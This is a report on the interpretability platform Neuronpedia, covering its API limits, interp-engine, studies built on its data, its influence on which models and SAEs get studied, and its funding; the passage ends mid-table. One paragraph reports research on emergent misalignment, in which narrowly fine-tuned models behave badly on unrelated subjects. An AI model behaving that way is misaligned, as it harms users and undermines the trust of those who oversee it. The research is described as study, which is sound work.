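The first step, finding a feature's top examples, usually takes the most computing because the model has to process the whole text sample, even for one feature. The same run can cover many features, so it makes sense for one organisation to do this once and store the results. Each label costs little, so storing labels saves serious money only for people who need hundreds of thousands.

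The larger the model, the more hardware a researcher saves by using Neuronpedia. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher running the model independently would need at least two H100s or would have to compress the weights. Neuronpedia added the model in November 2025, "just in time for your ICLR rebuttals". ICLR is a major machine learning conference, and rebuttals are authors' replies to reviewers, who often ask for tests on a larger model.

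*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an experiment done both with and without the site's data. The study used GPT-5-mini to describe and group the nodes of attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, on 100 prompts like the Dallas question. For transcoder features, Neuronpedia already had example texts and promoted tokens. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the model's neurons, which the site did not host at the time, so they had to collect example texts and compute each neuron's promoted and suppressed tokens themselves. To make the comparison fair, they matched their example texts to the Gemma Scope pages in text collection, number of tokens and passage length.

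### The API and its limits

Users can do most of what Neuronpedia's pages allow through its API as well. With the site's Python library, they can retrieve a feature's examples and labels in one line of code by giving its model, source and index. According to Neuronpedia's guide to the library, some calls, such as those that upload a new direction, need a key, which is free. A steering call returns both the ordinary reply and the steered one, so users can compare them without making a second request.

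The default limits are high enough to try out an idea but too low for many full experiments. A test on the scale of *AxBench*, with 500 concepts, 14 strengths and five instructions, needs 35,000 steered replies for one layer. At Neuronpedia's limit of 240 requests an hour, this would take about six days. For natural language autoencoders, the default limit comes to 1,920 tokens an hour, or fewer than four conversations of 500 tokens.

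Researchers can email Neuronpedia to ask for a higher rate limit. Lin wrote in June 2025 that these increases are free and last for a set period. The staff prefer that people download stored data as whole files, and Lin and Chanin warn that programs fetching features one at a time will eventually hit rate-limit errors. *API and Exports*, an older Neuronpedia guide, says that staff can usually export a missing SAE within 48 hours of a request.

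### interp-engine

Looking up a stored page takes little computing, but the site has to run a model to steer it, test a text or make a graph. On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the software that now runs these models for Neuronpedia (Lin, 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*). It is open source, so researchers can also run it on their own hardware.

interp-engine builds on vLLM, a program that many companies use to run language models quickly. Lin says that standard vLLM gives access only to the residual stream. interp-engine lets users read and change activations at 34 standard places, called hook points, including places inside the attention blocks. A hook point has the same name in every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. A researcher comparing two models can therefore use the same code for both, without first working out how each model's developers named its parts.

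Lin reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on the same model, interp-engine finished a reply about seven times faster, with the same output. The first figure is probably so much higher because throughput measures the total work completed in a given time, and vLLM gains much of its advantage by handling many requests together. A single user should expect a speedup closer to seven times.

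Both figures use Transformers as the baseline, which is slow because it is designed more for flexibility than speed. A comparison with plain vLLM would be more useful because it would show how much the extra access slows vLLM down. Lin describes the result as "near-production speeds". He also reports that checking the outputs of more than 50 models against other software uncovered errors in some of those other programs.

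Lin says the extra speed allows Neuronpedia to raise its rate limits, host larger models and accept longer texts. The site's documentation still lists a limit of 240 steering requests an hour.

### Studies that used the site

#### Grouping the features in a graph automatically

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) asked whether a program could sort a graph's features into meaningful groups. They cited an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. They used Neuronpedia's API to generate their graphs and measure the features' activations.

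Their method uses a language model to write four or five new prompts, called probes, that resemble the original. The program then compares where each feature is active across all the prompts. For example, in the Dallas prompt, feature 74108 in layer 20 was active on the word "is", so it might have represented that word. In the probes it was also active on "the" and "as", in places leading up to the word "capital", and its highest activation was about 63, compared with 3.6 in the original prompt. The program therefore named it "Say (capital)". It uses fixed rules to assign each feature a role and a name, and groups features that share both.

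Neuronpedia features a graph of the Dallas prompt that a person had grouped by hand, which gave Birardi and Paulo something to compare with. In their June 2026 revision, they report these results:

| Measure | Program | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 458 | 21 |
| Groups | 8 | 5 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

The program's higher completeness and replacement scores are weak evidence that it did better, because it kept about 22 times as many features and both scores tend to rise when a graph keeps more. The swaps are a fairer test. For each of the other 49 states, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for that state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, trying to make the model answer "Austin". The program's groups worked about as well as the person's. Swaps using random features never succeeded,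 and swaps using features chosen only by their influence in the graph succeeded for at most 6 states. The program required much less human work, although the person's graph of 21 features is easier to read.

The method worked less well on some other subjects:

| Question | Pairs tested | Program's groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
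| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A user who chose one combination of groups and one strength in advance would succeed less often than these percentages suggest. A swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations worked, and the researchers searched for a better strength when the default failed. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the large gap is still good evidence that the groups are meaningful.

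Neuronpedia provided the graphs, the activations and the human-made example. Birardi and Paulo say one L4, a modest data-centre processor, can reproduce the analysis of a single example in 14 to 24 minutes, so they could probably have done most of the work without the site. But they would have had to set up more software and find another human-made graph.

#### Counting patterns across 99 graphs

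Kenney wanted to know whether attribution graphs share a common structure. In *Applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, he counted small patterns of connections in 99 Neuronpedia graphs, covering tasks such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. He compared each graph with 1,000 randomly rewired versions of it.

The main result is that every graph had more feedforward loops than its random versions, by an average of 25.7 standard deviations. In a feedforward loop, one node affects another both directly and through a third. In the Dallas graph, for example, "Dallas" could promote "Austin" directly and also through "Texas". The overall pattern was similar across tasks. It was also similar across Claude Haiku, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B when Kenney compared them on one prompt.

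This is weaker evidence of a common way of reasoning than it may seem. Attribution graphs have no cycles, so any three nodes that are all connected to one another form a feedforward loop. The result could therefore just mean that connected nodes tend to share neighbours, as they would if most connections were between features about the same token.

The random graphs also seem to be flawed. Kenney intended all their connections to point forward, as in the real graphs, which would rule out two-way connections. But he reports that the random graphs have far more two-way connections than the real ones, which makes the figure of 25.7 hard to trust. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post for relying too heavily on AI-written text, though that rule concerns the writing and not the analysis.

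The site mattered more to Kenney's study than to Birardi and Paulo's. Kenney needed many graphs in one format, including some of Claude Haiku, whose weights aren't public. He could have collected the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's own publications, but assembling a varied set would have taken longer.

#### Using the labels as data

Several studies use Neuronpedia's labels as data. To train their labelling models, Meng and colleagues downloaded the labels and examples in bulk, removed duplicate examples and kept up to 12 per feature. Writing the 48,000 labels in their largest training set would cost about $480 at a cent each, or more counting the labels they rejected. Having the labels and matching activations in one place probably helped more than the money saved.

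*SAGE* (2025) introduced an AI agent that starts with four possible explanations of a feature and tests them. The researchers compared it with Neuronpedia's labelling method, using GPT-5 for both and giving each the same ten top examples from the site. They used Neuronpedia's API to measure activations on new texts. *SAGE* reports that the agent's explanations were better both for writing texts that activate a feature and for predicting its activations. The shared examples and language model make this comparison more controlled than many in the field, but it depends heavily on Neuronpedia for the data, the measurements and the competing method.

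Chen's study of fuzzing scores needed Neuronpedia's data and open-source code because its subject was the site's own tests. It found that a rule could do well by counting highlighted tokens. Chen downloaded stored tests through the API and reran 2,030 of them, replacing the language model that acted as judge with a program that recorded the exact prompts the model would have seen. Chen could not tell which version of the scoring code Neuronpedia had used for the original tests, because the site's 2025 installation did not specify one, but the versions Chen checked gave the same result on the main sample.

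#### Comparing SAEs with SAEBench

SAEBench tests whole SAEs instead of individual features. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, including Lin, Bloom and Chanin, published it in 2025. They used eight tests to compare more than 200 SAEs and put the results on Neuronpedia, where visitors can explore them.

In SAEBench, SAEs that scored better on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, were not reliably better on more practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the usual measures but much better on tests of whether features separate different concepts. This gave researchers a good reason to stop choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone.

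*Announcing Neuronpedia* had already listed benchmarks for SAEs among the site's plans in 2024. Three of the people behind the site co-authored the research, but the website itself played a smaller role, because the tests could have been run and published without it.

### Did the site cause this research, or only host it?

Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope collections are among the largest releases on Neuronpedia. DeepMind trained the SAEs and transcoders and put the weights on Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Neuronpedia provides the public browser, with feature pages, search and introductory demonstrations. Chanin and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 on the site in January 2026 and expected to finish its pages by mid-February. The weights were already final, so researchers who could run the models themselves did not have to wait for the pages.

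Many researchers run models and sparse autoencoders locally. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope to compare activations in different languages. The study covered all 26 layers, with 16,384 features in each, or about 426,000 in total. It needed the weights DeepMind had released but not Neuronpedia's browser. Processing many texts at this scale would be slow through an API with rate limits.

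Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In May 2025, during Anthropic's fellowship programme, they trained SAEs on Llama and Qwen models and found features that became more active in the misaligned versions, similar to the "misaligned persona" features that OpenAI had found. Neuronpedia added their SAEs in September, so the site didn't make the discovery possible, but it lets people without suitable hardware look at the features and steer the Llama model with them. The release covers seven layers of each model, and Neuronpedia's *7-RESID-POST-AA*, the page for one of the Llama SAEs, lists 131,072 features.

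For attribution graphs, the main alternative to Neuronpedia is to run Anthropic's library locally. According to the library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, users can view, label and group nodes in a browser on their own computer. Neuronpedia mainly saves them the installation and the hardware. Visitors made thousands of graphs in its first months, which suggests that this convenience attracted many people but doesn't show how many of them went on to do research.

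There is good evidence that Neuronpedia makes research easier to do and share, but little evidence that major findings depended on it. The best cases for a larger effect are studies of its own data, such as Chen's, and studies that need a large public collection, such as Kenney's. Asking researchers what they would have done without the site would help measure its effect, as would checking whether papers about an SAE become more common after its pages appear. That check would have to account for popularity, since Neuronpedia probably adds the most popular models first.

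## Does one shared site influence what the field studies?

Neuronpedia probably has some influence on what interpretability researchers study. Published counts show which models the site hosts and which models researchers use, but no study has isolated the site's effect. Many effects that people might attribute to the site begin earlier, when a company releases a model's weights or pays for training SAEs.

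### Which models and layers are easiest to study

Of the 43 models on Neuronpedia's home page in late November 2026, 21 were versions of Google's Gemma and 12 of Alibaba's Qwen, together 77% of the list. The other ten were three Llama models, three OpenAI models, two Olmo models from the research institute Allen AI, one DeepSeek model and one Pythia model from EleutherAI.

This count exaggerates Gemma's lead, because the site often lists the base and chat versions of a Gemma model separately. Counting each size in each generation once gives 12 Gemma models and 12 Qwen models out of 33.

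*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted the papers that use each developer's open models. The table compares these counts with Neuronpedia's list. The last column gives each developer's share of the roughly 22,900 papers that use at least one open model, and a paper can use several.

| Developer | Models on Neuronpedia | Papers using its open models |
|---|---|---|
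| Google | 21 (49%) | 4,372 (19%) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12 (28%) | 8,788 (38%) |
| Meta | 3 (7%) | 15,126 (66%) |
| DeepSeek | 1 (2%) | 3,815 (17%) |
| Mistral AI | 0 | 5,359 (23%) |

These papers cover research on language models in general and go back several years, which favours Llama. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives more recent figures. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen and 1.9% used Gemma.

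Interpretability researchers may choose differently, but there seems to be no published count of the models and SAEs they use. The closest substitute is *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of 1,026 findings about existing models, which a language model extracted from ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers. The selection favoured papers with interpretability terms such as "logit lens" and "activation patching". In the 2025 papers, the most-studied language models came from the Llama, GPT and Mistral families, so at that point researchers were not simply studying what Neuronpedia hosted. But they submitted those papers only about two months after Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope SAEs, too soon for the SAEs to have had much effect.

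The simplest explanation for all the Gemma models on the site is that Google DeepMind trained SAEs for them and gave them away. The first Gemma Scope collection had more than 400 SAEs and took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the second covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models. A researcher who needs SAEs for many layers of one model has few alternatives to Gemma Scope. *AxBench*, Arad and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Khan and colleagues all ran their main steering experiments on Gemma 2, and they would have needed Gemma Scope even if the website hadn't existed.

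*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) shows how the available SAEs can determine an experiment's design. The study compares features in six models, using SAEs that Neuronpedia hosts. Of these, the Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, while the Llama and DeepSeek SAEs use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active. A difference between the Gemma and Llama results could come from the models or from the SAEs. To separate the two, the researchers had to add another type of SAE for two of the Gemma models. Without a shared collection, though, comparing six models would have been much more work.

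#### Middle layers

Many of the newer models have very limited coverage. In June 2026 Lin and Chanin listed 14 new SAEs, each for a single layer of a different model. The layer was typically near the middle, such as layer 11 of the 24 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Cost probably explains the limited coverage. The cloud company Modal donated the computing for two of the 14.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) points out that an SAE trained on one layer can describe only what that layer represents. Steering usually worked better at later layers in Arad and colleagues' tests, though not in Khan and colleagues' tests on refusal. If Arad and colleagues' result holds for the newer models, people who try steering them on the site will get a worse impression of SAEs than a later layer would give. This is a guess that nobody has tested.

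Google's advice also steers users towards certain SAEs. The download page *gemma scope 2 4b it* suggests visiting Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features each width offers, but except for full circuit analysis, it generally recommends SAEs with 64k or 256k features and medium sparsity, from a subset of the layers.

#### Early advantages that last

Models that were convenient to study early on tend to stay popular. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses four models, chosen partly for their prominence in the field. Three (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) are on Neuronpedia. The fourth is a small Qwen 2.5 model, which the paper describes as not yet extensively studied. *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide for learners, recommends GPT-2 Small for SAE research because trained SAEs already exist for it. These choices are reasonable because a new method is easier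 to check on a familiar model, but they help explain why researchers still study GPT-2 Small, which was released in 2019.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues more broadly that availability drives research. It cites more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used Meta's Llama, or models based on it, to develop safety and interpretability tools. It calls Llama's release a natural experiment, but there was no comparison group, and researchers might have done similar work on another open model. The evidence is also about releasing a model's weights, and a website that describes the model's features could have a much smaller effect.

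### What the home page promotes

Five of the nine releases that Neuronpedia features on its home page come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Anthropic and its fellows produced only about seven of the 37 releases on the full list, or 19%. Anthropic also helps to fund the site, which raises an obvious question about favouritism.

Another, more ordinary explanation is that most of the featured releases needed a new interface, such as the circuit tracer or the Jacobian lens, and Anthropic has recently developed many of the methods that needed one. Most of the releases that aren't featured are SAEs that fit the existing pages. Of the four featured releases that aren't from Anthropic, two come from Google DeepMind, one comes from OpenMOSS, and one is SAEBench.

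Featured tools probably get more visitors, but Neuronpedia doesn't publish figures to confirm this, and showing that those visitors changed their research would be harder still. Limited staff time is more likely to influence what the field studies. In March 2025 Lin wrote that collaborations "don't scale well" because they depend on the site's limited engineering resources. While the staff build an interface for one group's method, other groups have to wait or build their own. How much this affects the field's research is unknown.

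### Closed models

None of the 43 models is a closed frontier model. The site's main material on such a model is Anthropic's set of attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Neuronpedia did not cause this gap. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research. It also describes two services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar one in Europe, that give researchers free access to the internal states of open models. In *Modelpedia*, closed models had almost no findings from experiments that changed something inside the model.

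Closed models are also less reliable to study because companies withdraw them. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* found 1,348 papers for which major providers have shut down every closed model used, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service.

Even so, the gap limits what researchers can learn from Neuronpedia. Someone who sees thousands of clear features in Gemma might assume that the strongest closed models work the same way. Most findings in *Modelpedia* rest on one model and one dataset, so researchers would face this problem even without the site.

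### Permanent addresses for features that may not last

A permanent link lets anyone check exactly which feature a paper discusses. It may also mislead readers into thinking that the feature is a fixed part of the model, like a gene in a genome. Lin and Bloom compared Neuronpedia to the shared databases of modern biology when they relaunched it for SAE researchers in 2024. But two SAEs trained on the same model can have quite different features, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same DNA should find the same genes.

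#### Changing the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights.

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs the features of two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

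| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Two seeds, Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | 42% of features shared |
| Two seeds, Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features | 30% of features shared |
| Nine seeds, Pythia-160M, 32,768 features | About 35% of an SAE's features had no match in the other eight |

Some of the features with no match were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short pieces of longer words, often in other languages. So a clear pattern and a good label are weak evidence that another SAE would have the same feature.

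Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased that fraction. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, and earlier studies had found that small ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Bloom's original GPT-2 SAEs also use ReLU, so they may be more stable than many of the site's newer ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary much more.

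Paulo and Belrose did not test JumpReLU, the type of SAE in Gemma Scope, but they learned from Google DeepMind that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the first collection. Visitors to Neuronpedia therefore can't use that collection to check whether a Gemma 2 feature would also appear in an SAE trained with a different seed.

#### Changing the size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the number of features instead. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two from Gemma Scope. They wanted to know whether SAE features could be "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that can't be broken down further.

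To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, which they called stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the new feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, and the combined version counted it twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction.

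Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. A feature can therefore be missing from Neuronpedia simply because the SAE was too small.

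Larger SAEs also have features that combine simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine can have one feature for each combination. If "blue" is the direction (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1):

separate features: 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), sum of activations = 2

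combined feature: 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), sum of activations = 1.41

The combined feature has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it even though it adds no information.

To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o mini was given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its parts leave out much of what distinguishes the original features.

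*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a more direct test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four SAE types they tested recovered only 7–9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to break down, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its data fairly well with mostly the wrong features.

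#### Do the links mislead researchers?

These experiments measured how unstable SAE features are, but nobody has tested whether permanent links make researchers forget this instability. The people behind the site know about the problem. Bloom and Curt Tigges, then both at Decode Research, co-authored the study by Leask and colleagues, and Neuronpedia hosts the GPT-2 SAEs from it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and treat an SAE as one approximate way to divide up a model's activations. Neuronpedia could make this easier by hosting an SAE trained with a second seed for each of its most popular sources and showing on each feature's page whether it has a match in the other SAE. For now, a researcher whose claim depends on one feature should look for a similar one in another SAE of the same layer.

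### Questions that fit on a page

A feature's page makes it easy to check what one feature responds to in a short text. It is less useful for studying how features work together or what changes over a long conversation.

For example, Leask and colleagues cite the discovery that a group of GPT-2 features for the days of the week form a circle. A visitor who read each feature's page separately would probably not notice this. They also built their own website to show how features such as the Einstein one break down. This suggests that Neuronpedia's pages did not suit their question, but also that researchers can work around the format when they have a good reason to.

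The format may encourage beginners in particular to study single features, but no study has compared the questions people ask with and without the site. Anthropic designed this kind of page before Neuronpedia adopted it, so the site may have spread an existing habit more than it created one.

### Has the field spent too much effort on SAEs?

About 28 of the 37 releases on Neuronpedia's home page are SAEs, transcoders or tools that depend on them. If SAEs are less useful than researchers hoped, Neuronpedia may have helped keep too many people working on them by making them so convenient.

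#### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the best-known argument that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user wants to cause harm. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

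A linear probe, which uses all the activations, was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.999. A detector that used the best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector with a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

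The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A probe trained on an SAE's reconstruction scored lower than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar types of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. Neuronpedia made the weaknesses of SAEs easier to see. As one sign of the problem, the researchers mentioned that typing an arbitrary sentence into the site brings up features that don't seem to match clear explanations.

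In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simple methods could match SAEs, although they did not rule out advantages on other tasks. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a stronger baseline. This support is not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

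#### The replies

One commenter argued that DeepMind's test favoured the probe, because a probe trained on labelled examples should find the best direction for the researchers' definition of harmful intent. An SAE might instead find a slightly different concept that the model uses. This concept could be more useful for understanding the model, even if it scores lower on the task.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that SAEs can be useful without finding a model's true features. In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without examples labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that a simple method based on deleting words also did well on that task, which made it a less convincing demonstration.

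DeepMind's team found a use for SAEs too. They compared the features active on harmful and harmless prompts, and one of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without detecting harm. The team corrected such differences before making the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

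Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that SAEs may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The question-mark feature fits this argument well. But Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar dataset flaws without SAEs, so the advantage may be smaller than Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest.

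#### The supply kept growing

Google DeepMind continued to produce SAEs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give a "surge of recent work using SAEs" as the reason for training a second collection. All six had also co-written the negative results. Their decision is consistent with the March post, which said that SAEs would remain useful for some purposes. But it looks like a feedback loop, in which free SAEs lead to more papers and those papers become a reason to release more free SAEs. Neuronpedia is probably part of this loop because it made the first collection easy to browse. It is unknown how much of the surge would have happened if only the downloadable weights had been available.

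### Evidence that the site follows the field

Neuronpedia's staff often respond to what researchers are already doing. They host *AxBench* and its concepts, although its results were unfavourable to SAEs. In 2024 Lin and Bloom said they were "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs and wanted to find out as soon as possible if the method didn't work.

The dates on Neuronpedia's blog fit this too. In January 2026, ten months after DeepMind's post, the site announced the Assistant Axis, the first of six tools that year that needed neither SAEs nor transcoders. The order of events doesn't prove the negative results caused the change. Most of these tools came from outside groups with a new method to share, and Neuronpedia's staff kept adding SAEs.

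The site's choice of models has also moved towards what researchers use. Of the 14 new SAEs in June 2026, nine were for Qwen models and three for Gemma. Lin and Chanin ran a one-question poll on which models the site should support. Such a poll mostly reaches existing users, so a researcher who had given up on the site because it had no Mistral models probably did not vote.

Outsiders can also add code, datasets and other material. Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer* lets visitors add entries to its map of the field. In 2026 a contributor, Caleb DeLeeuw, trained early versions of a natural language autoencoder for a small Gemma 4 model on a consumer graphics processor with only 4 gigabytes of memory.

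When the site narrows researchers' choices, this can be useful because it makes results easier to compare. Arad and colleagues repeated part of *AxBench* with the same SAEs and showed that choosing better features improved the results. If each group had used its own model and SAEs, it would have been much harder to tell why their results differed. Lin also gives comparability as a reason for interp-engine's standard hook points.

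### How someone could measure the site's influence

Comparing the number of papers that use a model before and after it joins Neuronpedia would be misleading because the field is growing so fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. If the share of these papers using Gemma had stayed at a fifth during that growth, the number of Gemma papers would have risen from about 5 to 20 without any change in researchers' preferences.

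The neuron pages from November 2026 offer a better test, because neuron studies don't depend on anyone training an SAE and only nine models had neuron pages at launch. Over the next year or two, someone could check whether those nine models' share of neuron studies grows more than the share of models that were equally popular beforehand but had no pages. If it does, the pages are probably part of the reason.

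## Who pays for Neuronpedia, and what would remain if it closed?

Neuronpedia depends on grants and donations. The site is free and has no advertisements, and according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), it has no plans to make money. Decode Research runs it, and Ashgro, a charity that handles money for smaller projects, receives grants on its behalf. If the site closed, the code, the model weights and probably most of the data would survive, but everything that runs on the site's servers would stop.

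### The people behind the site

In early 2024 Lin did all the programming, design, maintenance and user support himself, working more than 70 hours a week. He then formed a small team at Decode Research with Bloom and Curt Tigges, who have both since left. Bloom now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. Manifund is a charity through which individuals with a budget, called regrantors, choose projects to fund.

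One of these regrantors is Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In a comment on Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, Nanda regretted that Tigges, whom he called the main person at Decode with a research background, had left. He asked David Chanin to apply for a grant and funded the request in full. Chanin has since co-written several of the site's announcements and trained many of its newer SAEs. Outside contributors have also added natural language autoencoders and other material.

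Lin remains the main engineer, so losing him could be a bigger threat to the site than losing any one grant. He released the code in March 2025, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. At the time, he thought the biggest risk was that the code wasn't documented or organised well enough for other people to use, and he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

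### Who has paid for it

| Year | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Austin Chen, through Manifund | $2,500 |
| 2023 | A three-month grant from an effective altruism fund | Apparently $25,000 |
| 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | One year of funding |
| 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $133,000 |
| 2025 | Neel Nanda, through Manifund | $6,800 |

Chen gave the $2,500 in July 2023 for work Lin had already done, which Chen estimated would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. The $25,000 is how much Lin reduced his Manifund request after another funder approved a grant, probably the three-month one. As that grant ran out, Lin was already using his own money for servers and other bills. By 9 February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was paying for everything himself, according to Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those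 creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks, then paid for a year. The fund might be harder to persuade now. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported in *May 2023 to March 2024* that it had raised its standard for interpretability grants because other funders had become more interested in the field. They called the change mild to moderate.

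The $133,000 from Tallinn, a figure from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), was for Decode Research's general costs. Nanda's grant, which supported Chanin's work, is much smaller. Its amount comes from Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, a list of his donations.

In 2026 Neuronpedia listed its supporters as Decode Research itself, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (a fund for AI safety projects), Anthropic, Manifund and others. The list doesn't include amounts. The four amounts in the table add up to about $167,000, which is less than Lin said he needed for one year. Most of the money has therefore probably come from grants whose size isn't in the table.

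### What the site costs

In early 2024 Lin asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |

Servers and databases cost $36,000–60,000 a year, at most about a quarter of the budget. Lin described the budget as close to the minimum and said $500,000 would be ideal, mainly so he could pay other people to take over some of his work.

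The site's present costs are probably much higher. At the time, Neuronpedia hosted only GPT-2 Small, which could run on ordinary processors. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, but said the graphics processors for it would be expensive. The site now runs Llama 3.3 70B, which needs two H100s at full precision. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, running two all year costs about $35,000, nearly as much as the lower estimate for all the servers in 2024. Neuronpedia may save some of this by loading large models only when someone needs them.

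New collections also bring one-off costs. Decode Research planned 40 million labelled dashboards for the first Gemma Scope, and had made about 20% of them when it asked Manifund for help with the rest. The labels alone would cost about $6,400 at EleutherAI's 2024 estimate for GPT-4o mini, or $400,000 at a cent each. The choice of labelling model can therefore affect the budget more than a year of server costs.

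### What would survive a closure

| Part of the site | What would probably happen |
|---|---|
| Code | Survives in public copies |
| Weights of the language models | Survive, because their developers publish them elsewhere |
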